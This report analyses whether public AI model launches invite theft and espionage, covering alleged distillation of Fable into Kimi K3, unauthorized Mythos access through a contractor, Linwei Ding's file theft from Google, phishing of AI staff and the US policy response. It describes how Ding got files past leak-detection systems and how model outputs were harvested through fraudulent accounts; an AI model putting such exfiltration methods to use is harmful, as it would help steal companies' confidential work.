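On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that anyone may download, and advertised performance close to Fable 5's. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (Acharya and Chiacu, 2026, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*). He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of accessing American models.

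Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence for the accusation and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left Moonshot enough time for the alleged theft.

The dates are tight, but they left time to collect enough data from Fable, at least for a company with a distillation network already running. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, suspended it for everyone on 12 June because of the US export order, and restored it on 1 July. Outsiders could therefore use it for about 18 days before K3 came out, three in June and 15 in July. At the average rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, nearly 690,000 interactions a day, a copier could have collected some 12 million answers in that time.

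Using the data in time would have been harder. The longest stage of building a large model, pretraining, teaches it to predict huge quantities of text. A shorter stage, post-training, then improves its answers and its skill at particular tasks. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and Moonshot had almost certainly finished most of its pretraining before Fable launched. Fable's answers could have helped with post-training, but Moonshot would have had to collect and sort them, train on them and test the result in about five weeks, including a 19-day gap in access.

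It is therefore plausible that Fable made a late and fairly small contribution to K3, but not that most of K3's ability came from Fable. A good deal of that ability may still have come from older Claude models, which Moonshot could have been querying for a year. The September advisory lists Fable as one of the 18 models that Moonshot used for K2 and K3, which is compatible with a small role.

One test result weakly supports this reading. British and American government evaluators found that K3's cyber abilities were well below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Fable's safeguards block many requests about hacking, so anyone copying Fable would have had trouble extracting that skill. But K3 might have been weak at hacking for other reasons, such as Moonshot's choice of training data.

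During the 19-day suspension, Fable was in the news around the world but no customer could use it, so a copier could not collect more of its outputs through customer accounts. If Moonshot did distill Fable, its opportunity came from the customer access that the launch and the relaunch provided.

### What China and the accused companies reply

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment on the September advisory, and Moonshot didn't answer CyberScoop's in July. But the Chinese embassy called the White House's first accusation, in April, "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

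The fullest reply is the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), from 27 July. The ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing and were a double standard. It pointed to the "extremely short interval" between the American and Chinese releases, and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The short interval gives some reason to doubt that K3 came from Fable, but much less reason to doubt the wider accusations, because other Claude and GPT models had been on sale for months or years.

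Distillation is common. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that it is "not inherently nefarious". Google distills its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics often distill commercial models for research. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna as examples. Researchers trained both on material from GPT models.

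The Fudan article also cites Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor. After outsiders found the name of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's software, the company admitted that it had built Composer 2 on that model. This isn't distillation, since Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to build on. Thinking Machines, another American developer, is a better example of distillation because it used K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. But using a model that its developer gives away is different from opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to use one that its developer won't sell you.

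A related objection is that American developers trained their models on other people's work without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and other copyright suits against AI companies continue. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't bear on whether the distillation took place. If anything, the claim that everybody distills makes announcements look less important as a cause, because a developer that routinely trains on other companies' models needs only access to the next one.

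### Washington's response

In an April memo to federal agencies, Kratsios promised to share intelligence about distillation with American developers, work with them on defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. He named no companies and accepted that distillation has legitimate uses. He also wrote that models made this way don't match the original's full performance, though they can look comparable on selected tests. That month, the State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments.

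A day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 43–0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would have the Commerce Department identify companies that extract models, publish a list of them and make sanctions possible. The IAPS authors welcomed both the memo and the bill but complained that Kratsios had specified no penalties and had ignored copiers' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent abroad. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

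K3's launch brought a sharper response. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions were "on the table", along with the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies generally need a licence to supply. The launch visibly affected a government, but it drew attention to Moonshot, the alleged copier. US officials already knew of the company, which the State Department had named in its April cable to diplomats, but by advertising a cheap model that nearly matched Fable, Moonshot probably made them act sooner and more publicly.

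In their September advisory, the agencies recommended that developers detect and limit distillation, change the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share information with one another, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The changes to answers could be subtle and secret, so that a copier would unknowingly train on worse data. The Next Web objected that a company could mistake an ordinary customer for a copier, and the customer would get poorer answers without knowing why. These measures concern access to models and would not require developers to publish less about what their models can do.

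The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that the government ordered the campaigns.

Kratsios predicted in the April memo that better detection would make distillation a fragile basis for a company's models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. There was some sign of this by November. One of the anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. The same source expected new American limits on overseas computing to delay the model further, perhaps into 2027 or beyond.

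If the source is right, the delay is good evidence that copying depends on being able to collect a model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed Z.AI by making their models' answers harder to collect, without having to hide what the models could do.

### How a forum group got into Mythos

Enthusiasts who met in a private chat group on Discord got into Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. No one has reported that they copied anything.

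Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, relying on documents and one anonymous source who feared reprisal. By then the group had been using Mythos regularly. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group still had access and had not used the model for cyberattacks.

The group drew on one member's job with an Anthropic contractor and on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps to train AI models. Both advantages came from Anthropic's business relationships, not from the announcement.

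Anthropic confirmed less than many headlines implied. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's systems, but didn't confirm who any intruders were, how long they had access or what they did.

No public account quotes a message from the group about the announcement, so its influence on their decision is a guess. The same-day timing makes it look like the trigger, and the group may have learned from it that Mythos was now running on systems outside Anthropic. The announcement probably also made the model more desirable to people who seek early access to unreleased models, because its developer considered it too dangerous for general release. But the group could already have learned that Mythos existed from Fortune, which reported the leaked details before the launch, and one member's job may have provided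 further news.

A quiet release would probably have led to the same result, perhaps a little later. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at the 40 or so companies had access to Mythos, and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". News of the model would have spread among so many people without a press release, and a group of enthusiasts that included a contractor was well placed to hear it.

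Publicity should matter most to hobbyists like these, but this group was unusual in knowing someone with a contractor's access. Thousands of other enthusiasts presumably read the same announcement on 7 April, and most of them could do nothing with it without such access.

Lindner also assumed, without offering evidence, that if a chat group had gained access to Mythos, China had too. An intelligence service with a source inside one of those companies would have needed the announcement even less than the group did.

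## Spies, insiders and phishing at AI companies

Employees usually know about a company's technology long before the public does. Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, helped develop the software that runs the company's AI data centres. In 2022 he began copying confidential files about the data centres. Because the case went to trial, the dates of his copying are public, so it is possible to tell which announcements came too late to have prompted it.

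### What Linwei Ding copied, and when

Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors said this got the files past Google's leak-detection systems (US Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*).

The files described Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it designs for AI, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They also covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines. A competitor could have used them to build data centres for training large models. The trade secrets in the charges concerned this equipment and its software, not the weights of a finished model.

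Prosecutors found more files as the case went on, citing over 500 in March 2024 and over 1,000 in February 2025. By a June 2026 hearing, the total was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

The table sets the prosecutors' dates beside Google's publicity about its AI chips and the launch of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made OpenAI famous.

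| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Google presents the fourth generation of its TPU chips at its developer conference |
| April 2022 | Google announces PaLM, a language model trained on 6,144 of those chips |
| 11 May 2022 | Google announces a large cluster of the chips in Oklahoma for cloud customers |
| **21 May 2022** | **Ding makes his first upload** |
| 13 June 2022 | The head of a Chinese start-up emails Ding about a job as chief technology officer |
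| 29 October 2022 | Ding leaves for China, where he stays for five months and meets investors |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| **2 May 2023** | **Ding makes his last upload** |
| By 30 May 2023 | Ding is running his own AI start-up in China |
| December 2023 | Ding downloads the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigns |

ChatGPT came out 193 days after Ding's first upload, so its release can't have prompted the theft. By then, more than half of the period in which he was copying had passed.

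Ding began stealing files ten days after the Oklahoma announcement, so the dates don't rule out Google's own publicity as the trigger. But he worked on the software for these data centres and could read the internal documents, so a public description of the chips would have told him very little. Prosecutors offered a simpler explanation, that he began stealing when the Chinese start-up was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The emails about the job came 23 days after the first upload.

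Publicity may have had more influence on what Ding did with the files afterwards. He was in China raising money for the first start-up when ChatGPT launched, and within six months he was running his own company, which promised to speed up the training of large models. Investors were probably more willing to fund such a company after ChatGPT came out. If so, the launch raised the value of files he had already taken.

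Ding also used Google's reputation to promote his company. A document about the company mentioned its experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". This would have impressed investors less if they had never heard of Google's data centres, so Google's fame may have increased what Ding could earn from the theft, even if it didn't give him the idea of stealing.

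### A proven theft and an unproven link to the Chinese state

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they raised this to seven counts and added seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found him guilty on all 14 counts, and an FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

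On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out former Google engineer Ding's seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let his seven theft convictions stand. Prosecutors had tied Ding to Chinese technology companies rather than to the Chinese state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

Much of the judge's doubt was about dates. The evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies, including his application to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, came from the autumn of 2023, but the copying had ended that spring. A prosecutor argued that he could have had the plan in mind from May 2022, but Chhabria didn't think a reasonable jury could infer an earlier intention from those later acts. The same caution applies to publicity, because Ding's use of Google's name in late 2023 doesn't show what he was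 thinking when he made the first upload.

The ruling also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), likewise thought that bad timing and ineptitude had weakened the proof that Ding intended to benefit a foreign government. An intelligence service that had recruited Ding would presumably have organised the theft better.

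On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

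In October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had given it seed money, and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

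The court record partly supports the idea that standing national priorities encourage theft. Ding showed his employees and investors Chinese policies that promote the country's AI industry. Talent plans offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who bring knowledge home from abroad, and those offers remain open whether or not an American company has just launched something. The policies and talent plans gave Ding a possible customer and a selling point for his presentations, though the judge found no proof that he was stealing for the state.

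### Intruders at OpenAI

A break-in at OpenAI in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT made the company famous, is the case that best fits the idea that publicity leads to theft. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed new work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* story reprinted in The Star.

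OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, he or she was the sort of attacker publicity is most likely to influence, and might not have bothered with OpenAI a year earlier. But the story rests on two anonymous sources, who gave no motive. People who followed AI closely also knew of OpenAI well before ChatGPT, so the hacker could have chosen it for reasons other than publicity.

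The next documented attempt looks more like the work of a foreign state. *Security Brief*, by the email security company Proofpoint, reports that in May 2024 hackers sent emails about an AI tool to fewer than ten people, all apparently directly connected to one leading American AI organisation. The emails encouraged them to open an attachment that would secretly install software for recording keystrokes and copying files. Proofpoint did not name the organisation, but in October 2024 OpenAI said that the same group had targeted its employees and that its defences had blocked the emails sent to their work accounts.

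Traces in the software suggested that the hackers spoke Chinese. Proofpoint thought they probably wanted private information about generative AI, but it wasn't confident enough to attribute the campaign to a particular state objective. The same group had earlier targeted an American telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. Given that range of targets, the group seems more likely to have added AI to its existing interests than to have started a new spying programme.

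Proofpoint suggested that US efforts to limit Chinese access to generative AI might have triggered the campaign by leading hackers to pursue people who already had access. The campaign coincided with a Reuters report on those efforts on 8 May 2024, but Proofpoint first saw the malicious files the same day, so the hackers had probably prepared them before the report appeared. They might still have been reacting to earlier American policy, because Washington had been restricting China's access to AI chips since October 2022. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-4o, came out on 13 May, too late to have prompted the emails.

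But publicity may have helped the hackers find people to target. Nearly all the email addresses in the group's campaigns seem to have been publicly available. A staff page or a paper's author list can be more useful to attackers than a test score because it gives them someone to email.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that someone also planted a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. The device could pick up plans for a launch, but it would be just as useful to an intelligence service with standing orders to collect anything the company discussed. The find shows that somebody wanted to hear OpenAI's conversations and had the physical access to do it.

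The November 2026 article also cites "the Nvidia affair" and a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a data company that works for the American military, as reasons for Silicon Valley's new concern about spies. Both companies were famous by then. Most AI developers train their models on Nvidia's chips, so foreign intelligence services would have known about the company without another product launch.

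### Hackers who pretended to be AI insiders

In other campaigns, hackers targeted people who shape American AI policy rather than people who build AI. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes these attempts to TA419, Proofpoint's name for a group it considers aligned with China.

In February 2026 suspected Chinese hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, asking in the subject line for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July they posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and Caroline Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department economist. They invited experts to join an AI policy panel that didn't exist, or to help with a Senate report on AI export controls. Later messages contained malicious files or tried to get the recipients' passwords, according to Stan (2026), in *Suspected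 Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*.

These emails went to fewer than ten people at think tanks, universities and law firms. Proofpoint concluded from the group's choice of targets that it wanted to know how the United States makes AI policy and wasn't trying to steal technology. Proofpoint linked the group to China based on the group's malware, servers and targets. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

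This campaign, too, seems to have grown out of older work. TA419 had been targeting American and Japanese think tanks, defence companies, universities and law firms since at least 2025. This is what one would expect of an intelligence service that has a permanent interest in American and Japanese policy and turned to AI once AI became an important part of that policy.

News about AI was still useful to the hackers as bait. An analyst is more likely to answer a stranger's questions about the military use of Claude if Claude is already being publicly debated. The July emails about export controls came only weeks after the American government restricted Claude Fable 5, when many real researchers must have been asking for advice on the same subject.

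This suggests that an announcement could lead to espionage indirectly. A company announces a powerful model, officials begin to discuss how to respond, and foreign spies then try to read the officials' and advisers' email. The launch may therefore increase the risk even for someone who has never seen the model's code, such as a law professor. But Proofpoint published nothing that links the February or July emails to a particular announcement, and the restriction on Fable would have interested Beijing even if Anthropic had launched the model quietly.

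### The theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets

Chipmaking is a useful comparison because manufacturers announce new processes years before they can use them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, presented its 2-nanometre process in June 2022 and promised production in 2025. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer and two people who were still employees at the time of the alleged theft with stealing secrets about the process.

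The former engineer had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of its manufacturing equipment. Prosecutors said he repeatedly asked his old colleagues for confidential information between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. They said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines and win more of TSMC's orders for the new process.

The publicity is unlikely to have caused this theft, although it came at least a year earlier. A supplier hoping to sell machines for a new production line learns about that line from its customer. The alleged thief had also worked with the people he asked, so he knew whom to approach. The requests came while TSMC was choosing equipment and preparing for production, which explains their timing better than a presentation in 2022 does.

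Ding and the former TSMC engineer both knew their employers' technology through their jobs, and each had a business reason to want the files. Ding started copying files too early for ChatGPT to have been the cause. TSMC's announcement came early enough that it could have played a part in the theft there, but the engineer would have had the same motive and contacts without it.

### What the companies do about spies

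AI companies have begun to protect themselves more like government agencies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and has separated parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to a *Financial Times* report that Constantin summarises. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, sits on its board.

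Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It has also set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. At Meta, the lab working on the most advanced AI has a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Most of these measures concern people who are already inside a company or can talk their way in. Access controls such as turnstiles don't limit what a company publishes. The companies' spending suggests that they regard access as the weakness they can reduce, though they may also consider publicity too valuable to give up.

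Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic had to describe its main risks to investors in a public filing. It wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. As Constantin reports these warnings, Anthropic did not give publicity as the reason for the targeting, so the applicants may have been drawn by a launch, a high salary or a standing order from a government.

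The share offering determined when Anthropic had to publish the warning, so the filing's date is weak evidence of when the false applications started. The filing came a few months after the launches of Mythos and Fable, but the company might have been dealing with impostors for years.

The new precautions may not stop a determined state. The *Financial Times* reported in December that the leading AI laboratories were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which isn't meant to stop a capable intelligence service. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* notes that the claim rests on two anonymous sources and that Reuters couldn't verify it. If the report is accurate, a foreign service that already wants a laboratory's secrets has a reasonable chance of getting them, and keeping quiet about the next model would do little to reduce that chance.

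### How thefts come to light

All these cases are public because someone noticed and disclosed them. The table shows how long that took and how well established each claim is.

| Case | When it happened | When the public learned | How it came to light | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | May 2022 to spring 2023 | March 2024 | Criminal charges | Theft proved at trial; espionage convictions overturned; both sides appealing |
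| OpenAI staff forum | Early 2023 | July 2024 | Two anonymous sources told *The New York Times* | Reported; hacker not publicly identified |
| Phishing of OpenAI employees | May 2024 | 2024 | Proofpoint found the emails | Attempt documented; link to a state not proved |
| Emails in the names of AI insiders | From February 2026 | October 2026 | Proofpoint found the emails | Attempts documented; Proofpoint attributes them to a China-aligned group |
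| TSMC's 2-nanometre process | 2023 to 2025 | August 2025 | TSMC's own monitoring, then criminal charges | Charged in August 2025 |

In April 2023, OpenAI told its staff about the forum break-in but kept it from the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. It didn't inform the FBI either, and its executives saw no threat to national security. The public found out 15 months later through the two anonymous sources. A similar break-in at an unknown start-up would probably never have reached a newspaper. Journalists look for stories about famous companies, so a list of known thefts will contain too many famous victims even if thieves choose targets at random.

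Investigators can create the same bias. After a much-publicised launch, a company may check its records more carefully, and the FBI may take its complaints more seriously. Suppose that a company suffers five thefts in the year before a famous launch and five in the year after. If investigators discover one in five of the earlier thefts and three in five of the later ones, the public record will show one theft before the launch and three after it. The launch will seem to have tripled the danger when the number of thefts hasn't changed. (These figures are only an illustration.)

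The bias can also hide an effect of publicity. A spy who decides to act because of an announcement may need years to place someone inside the company, and a skilled spy may never be caught. Ding, whose methods the judge found feeble, copied files for almost a year and was still employed at Google that December. People who steal more carefully are missing from the court records, and they are more likely to work for an intelligence service. The known cases are therefore better evidence about opportunistic employees than about professional spies.

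Even a good court record may leave out the thief's reason for choosing a target. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding took trade secrets, and they tried to prove that he meant to help the Chinese government. Neither charge depended on whether he had read Google's announcements, so prosecutors had little reason to ask.

AI companies could produce better evidence by counting the attempts that fail. Their security teams see many suspicious emails and fake job applications that never become public. With weekly counts, they could compare the weeks after a launch with quieter ones. They would need to track the proportion of applications that are fake as well as the number, because a successful launch also attracts more honest applicants.

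## How the announcement of Claude Mythos drew in governments

Governments leave more evidence of their reasons than thieves and spies do, because officials hold meetings, talk to reporters and publish orders. For Claude Mythos Preview, that evidence runs from a leak in late March 2026 to an executive order on 2 June.

The White House at first wanted little to do with regulating AI. On 20 March it published a framework for AI legislation that would leave American companies largely free to develop the technology and stay ahead of China, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026). But the framework also called for "appropriate agencies" to be able to understand the most advanced models and what they mean for national security.

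### The leaked draft and the private warnings

Fortune broke the news of Mythos six days later. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the software behind Anthropic's blog made uploaded files public unless somebody changed a setting, which left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who looked for them. In one of them, a draft blog post, Anthropic called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could cope. Anthropic blamed human error, closed off the files and confirmed that a small group of customers was testing the model. The draft already had headings and a publication date, so the company evidently planned to publish something similar soon.

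By 29 March, Anthropic was also privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) reported that an Anthropic official later said the company had briefed senior officials on the model's full abilities, in both attack and defence, before any release outside the company. Customers were already testing the model when Fortune's story appeared, so if the official was being exact, the briefings began before the leak.

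About a week before Mythos launched, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Vance had championed deregulation but became more worried after a White House briefing on Mythos, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. Senior members of the government were therefore already working on the problem when Anthropic officially announced the model.

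### What Anthropic claimed and what it withheld

Anthropic wrote in its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

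Anthropic withheld the model from the general public, along with details of unfixed flaws. For many of those flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but it will let Anthropic prove later that it knew about the flaw on 7 April. Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure important software with the model, and more than 40 others received access.

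Anthropic sought some of the attention it got. In its post, it mentioned "ongoing discussions" with American officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, and offered to work with local, state and federal representatives. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), "It's very clear to us that we need to talk publicly about this." He expected other companies to release comparable models within six to 18 months and wanted the security industry to prepare.

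### Banks, agencies and foreign regulators

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

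Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that Friday that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Graham's account gives the government less credit. He told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

Foreign regulators also responded quickly. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a meeting with bank and insurance executives. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, said that Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). At the end of May, Bailey said that British banks still hadn't worked out how to get access to the model.

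American agencies wanted access as well. The Treasury was seeking it within a week, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). Civilian departments such as Energy and the Treasury help protect the electric grid and the financial system, and could use the model to find where companies and local governments were vulnerable, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

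Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that two weeks after the launch, other agencies were using the model, but CISA, which leads the defence of civilian networks, had a briefing from Anthropic and no access. Even in June, federal technology leaders were complaining privately that the White House cyber office hadn't told them enough about how to use it, according to Defense One (2026).

On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They set aside a separate dispute with the Pentagon and focused on how other departments might work with Mythos. One American official complained in Axios' *Scoop* that Anthropic was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and said it was succeeding. The following week Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to the staff of a House committee, according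 to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

### An order drafted, dropped and signed

The White House then drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) attributes the draft to concern about systems like Mythos. The order would have invited developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 90 days before release.

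President Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system and slow American companies down. Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the final hours, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump said the order "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

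Some of the president's supporters wanted much more. Days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 like-minded figures had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

Trump signed a revised version of the draft in private on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared the two and found them substantially the same, except that the government's preview period had been shortened from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

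Much of the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns the government's own defences. It directs agencies to protect their networks, hire more security specialists and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which companies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It also gives agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

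A developer can ask whether a model it is building falls into that category. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order rules out using this section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and it sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part.

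Companies that stay out may still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. The disclaimer also covers only the order's section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later the government used such powers to put export controls on two newer Anthropic models.

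Parts of the order look like a response to how Anthropic had released Mythos, though it mentions neither the company nor the model. By 7 April some private partners had been using Mythos for several weeks. Two weeks later, CISA still did not have it. Under the new framework, the government would get a model first and help decide who got it next. Officials may have been reacting as much to getting access after private partners as to anything Anthropic said about the model's abilities.

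### What the public statement added to the briefings

The differences between the March framework and the June order suggest that Mythos affected policy in Washington. But officials could have learned about the model from Anthropic's briefings, the leaked draft or the announcement. The table shows what each group could have known before 7 April, with an estimate of what the announcement added.

| Reaction | Information available before 7 April | What the announcement probably added |
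|---|---|---|
| Vance and Bessent question technology chiefs, about a week before the launch | Private warnings and the leaked draft | Nothing, because it came later |
| Treasury and Federal Reserve meet bank chiefs, 7 April | Private warnings and the leaked draft | Little, except perhaps the choice of date |
| American agencies ask for access | Briefings for some agencies, and the leaked draft | Examples of what the model could do, and news of who already had it |
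| Canadian and British regulators consult banks | The leaked draft; no private briefing is publicly known | Most of the detail and much of the urgency |
| White House drafts an order | Briefings for senior officials | Pressure to be seen to act |

The date of the bank meeting bears on whether the launch prompted it. GZERO Media puts the meeting three days after the launch, which would make it look like a response. Bloomberg and RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting, put it on the Tuesday, the day of the launch. Most of the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings, so Bessent could conceivably have read the post and gathered them within hours. But one of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had briefed senior officials and key people in industry before the release, which would explain the same-day meeting much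 more simply.

The announcement was probably news to people lower down in government, since a briefing for senior officials doesn't necessarily reach those who would have to use a model or defend against it. Nextgov/FCW quoted a person familiar with several intelligence agencies who said the agencies were reacting to the announcement, and another person who had heard NSA analysts talking about the release.

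The announcement also made it harder for officials to do nothing. Once Anthropic had made the matter public, interviewers and members of Congress could ask officials what they were doing about it, whereas after a private warning officials could decide quietly whether it deserved their time. Hassett, for instance, made his remarks when asked about the bank meeting.

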